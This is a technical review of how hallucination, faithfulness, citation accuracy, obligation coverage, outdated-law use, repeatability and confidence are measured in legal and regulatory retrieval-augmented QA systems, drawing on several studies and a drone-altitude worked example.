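In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) measured both rates for eight systems that answered questions in English about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and in French about Luxembourg's civil code. Each system combined one of two search methods, BM25 keyword search or the E5 embedding model, with one of four language models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-4 or GPT-5. The newest model, GPT-5, dates from 2025.

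The answers came from ClaimRAG-LAW, a benchmark introduced in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*. It has 317 questions, 149 on the GDPR and 168 on the civil code. GPT-4 generated the questions and reference answers, and a legal expert reviewed them. Most of the questions (268) are general legal research, while 33 ask for specific facts, 13 contain a false premise, and 3 depend on a jurisdiction or date.

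The table gives the hallucination rates in per cent. The figures in brackets are "strict" rates, which are meant to count only contradicted claims.

| System | GDPR, claim-level | GDPR, answer-level | Civil code, claim-level | Civil code, answer-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama | 4.6 (3.5) | 29.5 (20.8) | 17.9 (5.0) | 45.8 (24.4) |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 3.4 (3.3) | 20.1 (20.8) | 16.4 (6.6) | 41.1 (27.9) |
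| BM25 + GPT-4 | 2.9 (2.3) | 30.9 (14.7) | 4.1 (4.4) | 15.5 (20.8) |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 1.5 (0.9) | 20.1 (10.7) | 1.2 (6.1) | 8.3 (16.6) |
| E5 + Llama | 9.5 (3.4) | 48.3 (24.1) | 11.2 (8.8) | 32.1 (27.9) |
| E5 + Mixtral | 4.7 (2.6) | 21.5 (10.7) | 4.7 (6.8) | 13.7 (20.2) |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 3.0 (2.5) | 20.1 (11.4) | 3.3 (4.4) | 9.5 (14.8) |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 5.6 (1.5) | 36.2 (5.3) | 4.9 (6.3) | 22.0 (20.8) |

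BM25 with GPT-5 had the lowest claim-level rate for both laws. On the GDPR, only 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated, yet 20.1% of its answers contained a hallucination. Its answers were long, with an average of 17.9 claims. If each of 18 claims independently had a 1.5% chance of being hallucinated, the chance of at least one in an answer would be

1 − (1 − 0.015)¹⁸ = 0.24

The actual share of answers with a hallucination was slightly lower because some answers had several. The system produced 51 hallucinated claims in 30 of its 149 answers: 15 answers had one, 11 had two, 3 had three and 1 had five. Those 51 claims are 1.9% of the total of about 2,670. The published 1.5% appears to be the average of the rates for individual answers, which gives less weight to each claim in a long answer.

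The two rates can also rank systems differently. On the GDPR, BM25 with GPT-4 had a lower claim-level rate than E5 with Mixtral (2.9% against 4.7%) but a higher answer-level rate (30.9% against 21.5%). The GPT-4 system averaged 13.5 claims per answer, compared with 6.0 for the Mixtral system. An operator who acts on whole answers would meet a hallucination more often with the GPT-4 system but would also get more information.

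Most hallucinated answers had only one hallucinated claim, but E5 with GPT-5 produced one GDPR answer with eight and one civil-code answer with nine. An answer-level rate counts these the same as an answer with one hallucinated claim.

Das and colleagues also compared questions written for legal experts, public officials and ordinary citizens. They report that expert questions generally led to fewer hallucinations, but the pattern depended on the system. On the civil code, BM25 with Llama hallucinated in 26.2% of answers to expert questions and 80.0% of those to citizens' questions. BM25 with GPT-5 hallucinated more often on expert questions (11.7%) than on citizens' questions (2.9%).

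### Why some strict rates are higher than the ordinary rates

Das and colleagues describe a hallucinated claim as one that is neutral or contradictory, and the strict rates count only contradictory claims. A strict rate should therefore never exceed the corresponding ordinary rate. But five of the sixteen strict claim-level rates do, all on the civil code, and so do five of the sixteen strict answer-level rates. The largest claim-level gap is for BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, where the ordinary rate is 1.2% and the strict rate is 6.1%.

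The benchmark paper helps explain this. Its "hallucination" scores are identical to the ordinary claim-level rates in all sixteen cases, and their definition comes from *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). Under that definition, a claim is hallucinated only if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports it.

The strict rates must use a different reference text, such as the reference answer alone. Suppose a search returns both the 2018 and the current text of section 107.39, and the system answers that flying a drone over bystanders is always prohibited. The old text supports this claim, so the ordinary rate doesn't count it. A reference answer based on the current rule contradicts the claim, so a strict rate that uses that answer would count it. Das and colleagues do not name the reference text for the strict rates, so this explanation is an inference. Differences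 between separate labelling runs could also have contributed.

If the references differ, subtracting the strict rate from the ordinary rate does not give the share of claims that are merely unsupported. Das and colleagues make this kind of comparison for E5 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, inferring from rates of 5.6% and 1.5% that most of its hallucinations were unsupported rather than contradicted. The contradiction labels are also unreliable. In the benchmark's own check, a legal expert agreed with only 2.6% of them on the GDPR and 24.2% on the civil code.

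The ordinary hallucination rate also leaves out some ungrounded claims. Ru and colleagues call claims "self-knowledge" if they match the reference answer but have no support in the retrieved passages. The model presumably drew these from its parametric knowledge. For E5 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, 8.6% of claims were self-knowledge and 5.6% were hallucinated. Faithfulness was 85.7%, so about 14% of claims had no support in the retrieved text. An operator could not have verified any of these unsupported claims from the passages, but the published hallucination rate includes fewer than half of them.

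Faithfulness, self-knowledge and hallucination should add up to 100%. Apart from small differences, they do for every system except BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, where they add up to only 94%. The 1.5% hallucination rate there is consistent with the benchmark's other columns, so the faithfulness score, printed as 90.9%, is probably a misprint for 96.9%.

### Questions with a false premise

A question with a false premise assumes a rule that doesn't exist. Das and colleagues give the example of asking how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, so a system has to reject the assumption to answer correctly. A similar question for a drone assistant would be how many days' notice Part 107 requires an operator to give a tower's owner.

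The 13 false-premise questions in ClaimRAG-LAW are too few for firm conclusions. BM25 with Mixtral hallucinated in all five of its answers on the civil code, while BM25 with GPT-5 hallucinated in none of its 13 answers across the two laws.

A legal expert then wrote 142 new questions, half on each law, with many more false premises. Das and colleagues ran these on the six systems that did not use Mixtral. The table gives answer-level hallucination rates in per cent for general research questions and false-premise questions.

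| System | GDPR, general | GDPR, false premise | Civil code, general | Civil code, false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama | 34.4 | 53.9 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 21.9 | 23.1 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 15.6 | 30.8 | 30.8 | 32.3 |
| E5 + Llama | 28.1 | 30.8 | 19.2 | 54.8 |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 15.6 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 38.7 |

Hallucination rates were higher for false-premise questions in ten of the twelve comparisons. BM25 with GPT-5 did not hallucinate on any of the benchmark's 13 questions, but it did in almost a third of its answers to the expert's false-premise questions.

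Das and colleagues conclude that the systems ranked consistently across the two sets of questions, but their figures only partly support this. On the civil code, the overall answer-level rate of BM25 with GPT-5 rose from 8.3% on the benchmark questions, the lowest of all eight systems, to 33.8% on the expert's questions, the same level as E5 with Llama. E5 with GPT-4 had the lowest rates on the expert's questions, at 4.2% on the GDPR and 8.5% on the civil code. The two sets of questions would therefore have led a buyer to choose different systems.

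Correct answers to these questions can also be hard to score. The correct answer about the tower, for example, is that Part 107 does not require notice to its owner. A few retrieved passages cannot establish this, because the requirement might be in a section the search did not return. A careful judge could therefore label the answer unsupported, which would lower its faithfulness score. The ordinary rate in the Luxembourg study avoids this problem if the reference answer contains the correction, because the reference answer also counts as support.

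### Real citations that do not support the statement

An earlier study, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), tested commercial products for American lawyers. In 2023, some legal research companies were advertising that retrieval let their tools avoid hallucinations. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. They registered the questions in advance so that they could not choose them based on the results, and graded the answers by hand.

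Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one in six questions, and Westlaw's tool on about a third. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62%, mostly because it could search only articles by the company's own lawyers. These products have since changed, so the rates are historical, but the researchers' error categories are still useful.

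The researchers divided correct answers into three groups. A "grounded" answer cites legal documents that validly support its main points. An "ungrounded" answer gives no citation for its main points. A "misgrounded" answer misinterprets a real source or cites one that doesn't apply. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. They counted a correct but ungrounded answer as only incomplete, because it made no false statement about a source.

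This use of "grounded" is stricter than requiring support from the retrieved text. An answer that accurately repeats a case from the wrong jurisdiction would score as fully faithful, but Magesh and colleagues would call it misgrounded. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law by citing *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. That case is real and no court had overturned it, so the answer would pass a check that the citation exists and is still valid. But the answer relied on the case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

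Inapplicable authority contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, 34% of Ask Practical Law AI's and 23% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool more often retrieved relevant text and then misread it, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinated answers. In several cases it stated the opposite of what the court had decided. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make an error.

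The three tools did best on false-premise questions, unlike the systems in the Luxembourg study. The scoring may be part of the reason. For these questions only, Magesh and colleagues accepted a refusal as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources.

### Support from the wrong passage

Grounding scores can be high even when the search has failed. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on Cambodian government and telecommunications documents. The study used 200 questions with expert-written answers and gave each language model the three best passages from a corpus of more than 7,000.

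The correct passage was among the three retrieved passages for only 28.5% of the questions, although a passage from the correct document was among them for 70%. Even so, Qwen3.5-9B had the highest faithfulness of the five models tested, at 0.859. Its factual correctness, which compares the claims in its answers with those in the expert answers, was only 0.303. The retrieved text supported most of the claims in its answers, but often didn't contain the correct answer.

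Factual correctness also falls when an answer omits something from the expert's answer or adds something to it, so this score does not mean that 70% of its claims were false. Some of the other retrieved passages may have contained the right answer, as happened with the false misses in retrieval tests. But a tester who looked only at faithfulness would have no sign that the search was failing.

An answer that accurately repeats and cites the superseded 2018 rule on flying over bystanders also scores 1 for faithfulness, citation recall and citation precision.

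### Citations added after the answer

A cited passage can support a sentence even if the model did not use it to write the sentence. The model may have answered from what it learned in training and then looked for a passage that fits. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the passage. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were not faithful.

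Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered a question from five passages and cited one passage for each sentence. The researchers then copied four consecutive words from a sentence into a passage that the sentence had not cited, and asked the question again. The passage it had originally cited was still available, so a model that chose citations by meaning should have cited it again.

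In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

In three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cited sentences. In a set based on web pages, it moved for 2.9%. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct final answers, did no better overall. Rates for regulatory text could differ from these.

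The control was to run the model on the same passages without the added words. It made no difference to these four figures, because the model had not cited the altered passage in its first answer. But it mattered a great deal when the words were added to a passage the model had already cited for another sentence. The model then cited that passage somewhere in its answer 79–90% of the time with the added words, and every time without them. Without the control, the 79–90% would look like severe post-rationalisation. Khan and Bhuyan point out that Wallat and colleagues reported rates without such a control, so the 57% may not measure the same effect.

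A system can also be designed to add citations after it writes an answer. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from what it had learned in training, then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers were almost as accurate as when the model read the passages first, but citation recall was 26.7% rather than 73.6%. Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's tool added citations in a second step and left out cases that its database marked as no longer good law. Some answers stated a rule from an overruled case with no citation, which made the claims most likely to be wrong the hardest to check.

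A citation added after the sentence was generated is still useful to an operator who reads the cited passage, provided the passage supports the sentence. But when a rule changes, a model that answers from parametric knowledge may keep giving the old limit after the corpus is updated, and a test on unchanged rules would not reveal this.

### High scores for saying little

The tower answer had a faithfulness of 0.6. If the model had written only that the drone must give way to aeroplanes, helicopters and balloons, and cited section 107.37, the answer would have scored 1 for faithfulness, citation recall and citation precision without telling the operator how high the drone may fly.

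Gao and colleagues tested two shortcuts of this kind. One used the top search result as the answer and cited it, and the other used only the first two sentences of that result. Both had almost perfect citation scores, so the researchers could detect them only with separate measures. The full result read unnaturally compared with human answers, and the two sentences contained few of the correct answers.

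Selecting answers by their citation scores can have a similar result. Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. Average citation recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8%, but the responses contained almost the same share of the correct short answers, 40.4% before and 40.2% after.

Testers can detect such omissions by also measuring recall, the share of the reference answer's claims that appear in the system's answer. This requires someone to write a complete reference answer for each question. On the GDPR questions in ClaimRAG-LAW, E5 with Mixtral and BM25 with GPT-4 had nearly the same faithfulness (91.9% and 92.4%), but the Mixtral system's answers contained 56.0% of the reference answers' claims, compared with 77.7% for the GPT-4 system.

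## Consistency with the regulation: contradictions, omitted conditions and superseded text

Recall against a reference answer detects omissions but weights every missing claim equally. Omitting a single condition of a safety regulation can make the whole answer dangerous.

Suppose the operator beside the 300-foot radio tower adds that the clouds begin 900 feet above the ground. Suppose also that the search returns all of section 107.51 and the assistant answers in two sentences. The first gives the 400-foot limit and the exception for structures, including the 400-foot radius. The second gives 700 feet as the limit beside the tower. Section 107.51(b) supports both sentences, so the answer scores 1 for faithfulness. It also scores 1 for citation recall and precision if each sentence cites the section.

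But section 107.51(d) requires a small drone to stay at least 500 feet below any cloud, so the highest lawful altitude that day is 400 feet. At 700 feet the drone would be only 200 feet below the cloud base, and the pilot of an aircraft descending out of the cloud would have little time to see it.

Leaving out a condition on a permission is more dangerous than leaving out an exception to a limit, because it makes the answer too lax. An answer that omits the exception for structures gives a limit of 400 feet, which is too strict but safe. If an answer on the European exception for tall obstacles doesn't mention the required request, an operator beside a 115-metre mast might climb to 130 metres when the limit is 120. An answer can also include an obligation but omit its threshold. "Stay below the clouds" is consistent with section 107.51(d), but it omits the required 500-foot distance.

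To measure completeness, an expert lists the conditions a safe answer to each question must state, and the answer's score is the share it states. For the tower question, the list could be the height limit, the 400-foot radius and the distance from clouds, so the answer above would score 2/3. Because an average can hide a dangerous omission, the expert can also mark some conditions as essential and fail any answer that lacks one.

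Knowing where a condition was lost also helps. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) sorts "must-have" statements into those that a retrieved passage supported and the answer used, those that a retrieved passage supported but the answer omitted, and those that no retrieved passage supported. The cloud limit is in the second group, so a better search would not have helped. In that study, both models gave less complete answers when they received retrieved passages.

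Asking a judge whether anything is missing works poorly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on clinical notes written from transcripts of consultations. They made 500 pairs, each with a sound note and a flawed copy. The copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered one in 202. Eight judge designs had to tell the flawed copy from the original. They scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the copy had added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it lacked a fact, on a scale where 0.5 equals guessing.

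Rewording the prompt or taking votes did not solve the problem. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones. A regulatory test has an advantage because an expert can write the list of conditions beforehand.

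### ObliQA and the RePASs score

Writing such lists takes expert time, so researchers have tried to extract the obligations automatically. Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RIRAG*, built the ObliQA dataset from 40 regulatory documents of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre. The rules cover financial compliance matters such as money laundering rather than physical safety, but the answers have a similar structure because a firm must know every duty that applies to it.

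GPT-4 wrote the 27,869 questions from passages that contain obligations. Of these, 21,187 are based on a single passage and the rest on two to six. One question asks what procedures a "Third Party Provider" must have for major operational and security incidents, and its gold passage requires effective incident management procedures, including detecting and classifying such incidents. Experts from the financial centre reviewed 991 questions and found all of them realistic. They judged 86.9% of the 1,847 passages attached to these questions relevant, and another 9% relevant but not a direct answer.

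ObliQA's questions often share wording with their passages, which probably makes retrieval easier than it would be with real users' questions. Keyword search had a recall at 10 of 76.1% on ObliQA, compared with 23.4% on the Korean fire questions, which came from the public.

Gokhan and colleagues also introduced the Regulatory Passage Answer Stability Score (RePASs), which scores an answer by comparing it with the passages and needs no reference answer. Despite the word "stability", it does not compare repeated answers.

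The first component is entailment. For each answer sentence *a*, a small language model estimates the probability that each passage sentence *p* entails it. The program keeps the highest probability for each answer sentence and averages these over the *N* sentences of the answer:

*E* = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ P(*p*ⱼ entails *a*ᵢ)

The contradiction component uses the same method with the probability of a contradiction:

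*C* = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ P(*p*ⱼ contradicts *a*ᵢ)

For obligation coverage, a classifier picks out the passage sentences that state an obligation. An obligation counts as covered if a second model gives a probability above 0.7 that at least one answer sentence entails it. The coverage score *OC* is the number of covered obligations divided by the number of obligations in the passages. The final score is

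RePASs = (*E* − *C* + *OC* + 1) / 3

In the tower example, suppose the highest entailment probabilities for the two answer sentences are 0.95 and 0.85, and the highest contradiction probabilities are 0.02 and 0.10. Then *E* is 0.90 and *C* is 0.06. Section 107.51 contains four obligations, on speed, height, visibility and distance from clouds. The answer covers only the one on height, so *OC* is 0.25, and

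RePASs = (0.90 − 0.06 + 0.25 + 1) / 3 = 0.70

The table shows how the score changes with the answer and the retrieved text if *E* and *C* stay the same.

| Obligations in the answer | Retrieved text | OC | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | All of 107.51 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Height and clouds | All of 107.51 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Height and speed | All of 107.51 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Height | Only 107.51(b) | 1.00 | 0.95 |

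Adding the speed limit, which the operator did not ask about, raises the score as much as adding the cloud limit. The formula has no term for the question, so it treats needed and irrelevant obligations alike. The last row shows a worse failure, in which the search misses the cloud rule and the same unsafe answer scores 0.95 because the program counts only obligations in the retrieved text.

An answer scores 1/3 if it covers no obligation and the passages neither entail nor contradict its sentences, because the formula adds 1. GPT-4's answers to the ObliQA questions scored 0.470, about 0.14 higher, and covered 22% of the obligations in the retrieved passages.

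Answers written by the financial centre's experts scored 0.810. Their coverage was perfect, but their contradiction score was 0.33, compared with 0.13 for GPT-4's answers. The experts are unlikely to have contradicted their own rules more often than GPT-4 did. Their higher contradiction score may result from comparing single sentences, since a general rule and its exception can look contradictory when a model processes each one alone.

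### Scoring high by copying obligations

The organisers used RePASs in a 2025 competition, which Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *The First Workshop on Regulatory NLP*. Nineteen teams took part, and the test had 446 unseen questions. A team from Athens, Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos (2024), asked in the title of *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* whether "obligation concatenation" was all a system needed. The team ran RePASs's own obligation classifier on the retrieved passages, joined the sentences it picked out and submitted them as the answer, without using a language model to write any text.

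They also submitted two systems that produced new text. One had GPT-4o-mini restate each extracted obligation as part of an answer. The other generated several answers with GPT-4o, kept the one with the highest RePASs, removed sentences with high contradiction scores and inserted missing obligations. The table compares them with the figures that the team lists for GPT-4o and for human experts. (The 0.859 for experts differs from the 0.810 in the *RIRAG* paper, although the team gives that paper as its source.)

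| System | E | C | OC | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted sentences, joined | 0.986 | 0.096 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Human experts | 0.837 | 0.260 | 1.000 | 0.859 |
| Readable answers, selected and refined | 0.446 | 0.031 | 0.502 | 0.639 |
| GPT-4o baseline | 0.769 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.583 |
| Extracted sentences, restated | 0.375 | 0.110 | 0.423 | 0.562 |

The extracted sentences scored 0.308 more than the readable answers. Entailment accounts for 0.18 of this gap and coverage for 0.15, while the readable answers regain 0.02 through fewer contradictions. A copied sentence entails itself, so it scores almost perfectly on entailment and coverage. A rewritten sentence may combine two rules or address the asker's situation, and the scoring models often fail to match it with any single sentence in the source. The restated obligations scored below the GPT-4o baseline, although they came from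 the same kind of extraction as the winning text. The gap is therefore weak evidence of which system would give better advice.

For the tower question, joined sentences would include the cloud limit, which the readable answer lacked. But they would also include the speed and visibility limits, leaving the operator to work out that the limit that day is 400 feet. Chasandras and colleagues acknowledge that such answers may not be useful to non-experts.

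Their system for readable answers also used RePASs to choose and edit its text, so its score of 0.639 is not an independent measure of quality. Two other teams scored even higher than the extracted sentences, with 0.973 and 0.971. The organisers' summary lists an "identity function", which returns its input unchanged, among the top team's methods for generating answers. The Athens team suspects that systems scoring above human experts exploit the metric.

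A tester can still use obligation coverage, but should report it separately from the other components and count only the obligations an expert considers necessary to answer the question. Those obligations must also come from the right version of the regulation.

### Testing for the version in force

To test whether a system answers from superseded text, researchers need a dated corpus, which stores each version of a provision with the first and last day it was in force. They look for an amendment that changed a rule and write a question about that rule as of a specific date, choosing one whose answer differs between the old and new texts. The gold passage is the version in force on that date. Questions about unchanged provisions serve as a control.

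If a drone-safety corpus contains both the 2018 and the current text of section 107.39, a tester could ask about the same flight over bystanders in 2019 and today, and check which text the system applies to each. If the question gives no date, the system should normally use the current text and identify it as current.

Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, built a corpus of 32,436 versions of French tax provisions. Tax law suits testing whether models use the right version of a provision, because one article can keep its number while its content changes every year. Article 219, for example, set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% for 2018, 31% for 2019, 28% for 2020, 26.5% for 2021 and 25% from 2022. The researchers asked eleven models 209 dated questions about less familiar figures. A program checked whether each answer contained the right article number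 and value, so the scoring did not depend on a judge that might be biased toward the current law.

| Text given to the models | Right version included (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 3.0 |
| Current version of the right article | 0 | 2.7 |
| Versions for the date in question, found by search | 99 | 98.3 |
| Right version of the right article | 100 | 99.1 |

The two low scores result largely from how the researchers chose the questions. They removed any question that a model answered correctly without documents in one of four attempts, and the current text lacked the correct value for 208 of the 209 that remained. The 2.7% therefore does not estimate how often an ordinary system gives outdated answers. The high scores are more informative because they show that models can use the right version when a search supplies it, although most of the questions named the article,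 which made the search easier.

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gives a better idea of the effect on real cases. It checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that about half cite a law that has since changed (67% for the Supreme Court). It then turned 1,670 decisions into questions and gave 13 open-weight models the provisions the court had relied on, once in the version in force when the case was decided and once in the current version. Three judge models graded the verdict and reasoning from 0 to 10 using the Thai bar examiners' rubric.

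With the current text, the average score fell by 0.25 points for amended provisions and 0.79 for repealed ones, but changed by only 0.01 in the control group. Among amended provisions, the average fell by 0.45 points on the 428 questions where the amendment had changed the relevant rule and did not fall on the other 331, where only the wording had changed.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. One section of the Thai Bankruptcy Act used to protect people who acquired rights in good faith from the effects of "the two preceding sections". An amendment replaced those words with a reference to section 115, so these people were no longer protected from claims under section 114. A similarity search would treat the two versions as almost the same.

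Citation scores barely fall when a model uses an outdated version of a rule. On questions where the rule had changed, the score for citing the right sections fell by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the section numbers were still correct. The researchers also examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found none that grades whether a model used the right version.

The losses are much smaller in the Thai study than in the French one. Each French question asks for a figure that has changed, whereas a Thai case may depend on several provisions, only one of which has changed. In answers about amended provisions, the models reached the court's verdict 57.6% of the time with the current text, which was the wrong version for these cases, and 59.2% of the time with the right version. The wrong version harmed the reasoning more often than the verdict.

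Prior and colleagues compared ways of finding the right version of the law for their 312 questions on German statutes. Two systems took the date from the question and searched only the provisions in force on that day. They gave fully correct outcomes for 83–87% of the 115 questions about recent amendments. The same models reached 24–40% without documents and 47–63% with web search. Many questions have a yes-or-no answer, so outcomes can be right by chance. One model without documents got 40% of the outcomes right but gave fully correct reasoning for none of them.

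Web search was also less reliable for older law, scoring 0.20 to 0.24 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) on questions set before late October 2014 than on later ones. The systems with date filters showed no significant difference. Web searches may favour recent pages, and the models that rank results can add to this bias. Prior and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such models ranked the same passages higher when researchers gave the passages newer dates.

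A date filter can fail when old and new rules apply at the same time. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases in a synthetic benchmark of 12,000 Korean questions about laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service. In one example, a university changes its graduation requirements, but students who enrolled before 2021 continue under the old ones. A filter that keeps only the newest document would remove the rule these students need. Other questions concern temporary emergency rules or renamed courses.

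For each topic, the researchers generated several versions of a document that share most of their text but differ in clauses such as deadlines or exceptions, so a search can easily return the wrong version. Their method penalizes a clause more heavily the further the date in the question is from the period when the clause applied. This raised nDCG at 10 by up to 28.6%. A language model wrote both the questions and the documents, so real amendments may be harder to interpret.

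### Repeatability

An answer is consistent with the regulation if it agrees with the rules. This is different from repeatability, which is how well a system's answers agree with each other when someone repeats or paraphrases a question. A system can do well on one and badly on the other.

A simple measure is the share of runs that give the most common answer:

*R* = *m* / *n*

Here *n* is the number of runs, and *m* is the number that give the most common answer. The tester first reduces each response to the part that matters, such as a height or a yes-or-no answer, so harmless differences in wording do not count. In this invented example, the assistant answers each question five times.

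| Question | Answers | Repeatability | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| How high may the drone fly over open ground in clear weather? | 400 feet, five times | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| How high may it fly beside the tower, with clouds at 900 feet? | 700 feet three times, 400 feet twice | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Can a flight over bystanders in the open be lawful today? | No, five times | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| **Average** | | **0.87** | **0.47** |

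The assistant gives the same wrong answer to the last question every time because it always retrieves the 2018 text, so more runs or a majority vote would not correct the error. The same problem occurred in the French test with current law, where the index held only one version of each article and could not return the version the question needed.

Reducing answers to a single figure can hide important differences. Two answers that both give 700 feet should not count as the same if only one mentions the 400-foot radius. The tester can catch such differences by comparing the essential conditions as well as the decision.

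Stable averages are also weak evidence of repeatability, because an average over many questions can stay almost constant while many individual answers change. When the Thai models searched the law themselves, each model's average score over 1,670 questions varied by at most 0.09 points across three runs, even for models that scored only 0.88 out of 10. These averages don't show whether individual answers stayed the same, so *R* has to be calculated from repeated answers to the same question.

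A few repeats can miss some of the variation. Cymbler and colleagues had kept only questions that no model answered correctly in four attempts without documents. When they ran the main test, at least one model nevertheless produced the correct value for 37 of the 209 questions. (They had replaced one of the models in the meantime, but they attribute the new answers mainly to random variation and to models working out the value.)

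Some models can also run at a setting that makes their output almost the same each time. Repeating a question word for word then reveals little, so paraphrases are more useful. "How high may I fly beside a 300-foot mast?" and "What is the ceiling next to a tower 300 feet tall?" should lead to the same answer, although the search may find different passages for each. A paraphrase must keep every fact that affects the answer. Changing the date of the flight or the height of the clouds makes it a new question. Prior and colleagues kept some pairs of questions that apply the same amendment to different people, events and dates. These pairs test whether a system applies a rule consistently across cases, which is harder than repeating an answer.

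## Uncertainty signals: does stated confidence track correctness?

An assistant that gives the same wrong answer about bystanders every time looks dependable. A confidence signal could warn the operator to check the regulation before flying. To be useful, the signal should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If it is a percentage, it should also be calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right.

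### How a system produces a confidence signal

The simplest signal is a stated percentage. The tester prompts the model for an answer and a confidence number from 0 to 100, and the model generates both as text. Hedging words such as "probably" are also generated text, but the tester has to decide what frequency each word implies. Regulatory language makes this harder. "The drone may fly up to 700 feet" grants permission, and a program that counts "may" as a hedge would misread it as doubt.

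Token probabilities come from inside the model. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. The probability of an answer *r* with *N* tokens is the product

P(*r*) = P(*r*₁) × P(*r*₂) × … × P(*r*ₙ)

where *n* = *N* in the last term. Long answers get low values: twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a product of only 0.36. Taking the *N*th root corrects for length and gives 0.95 again. The value still depends on wording, because a model that is sure of the limit may divide its probability between "700 feet" and "seven hundred feet". A related method, P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the option "true".

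Measuring disagreement among repeated answers requires only their text, so it also works with models whose probabilities are hidden. Developers can also train a separate predictor of correctness, usually a small model, on answers that people or programs have labelled right or wrong.

These signals can estimate whether an answer is true or whether the retrieved passages support it. A stated percentage should estimate whichever one the prompt specifies. For example, if the search returns the 2018 rule on bystanders, the model should give a high number when asked how well the passages support its answer, but could give a low one when asked how likely the answer is to be true today. A trained predictor estimates whichever one its training labels record. Token probabilities and disagreement show how strongly the model favours an answer given its prompt. They don't directly measure truth or support,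 but testers use them as a proxy for truth.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure disagreement in meaning and ignore differences in wording. They aim to detect "confabulations", which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one run to the next. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. The main experiments used ten answers.
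2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question.
3. A program estimates the probability of each group, either from the token probabilities of its answers or simply from its share of the answers.
4. The program computes the entropy over the groups *c*:

SE = −Σ P(*c*) ln P(*c*)

Suppose the assistant answers the tower question ten times. Six answers give 700 feet in various wordings, three give 400 feet and one gives 500 feet. Using shares, the semantic entropy is

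−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

Entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. If six answers agreed, the repeatability score would be 0.6 however the other four were divided, but entropy would rise as those four spread across more distinct answers.

The grouping step requires judgement. In one test, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others only as 1998. The method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. The same strictness could help with regulations, because it would separate "700 feet" from "700 feet within 400 feet of the tower".

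For longer answers, the researchers split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim.

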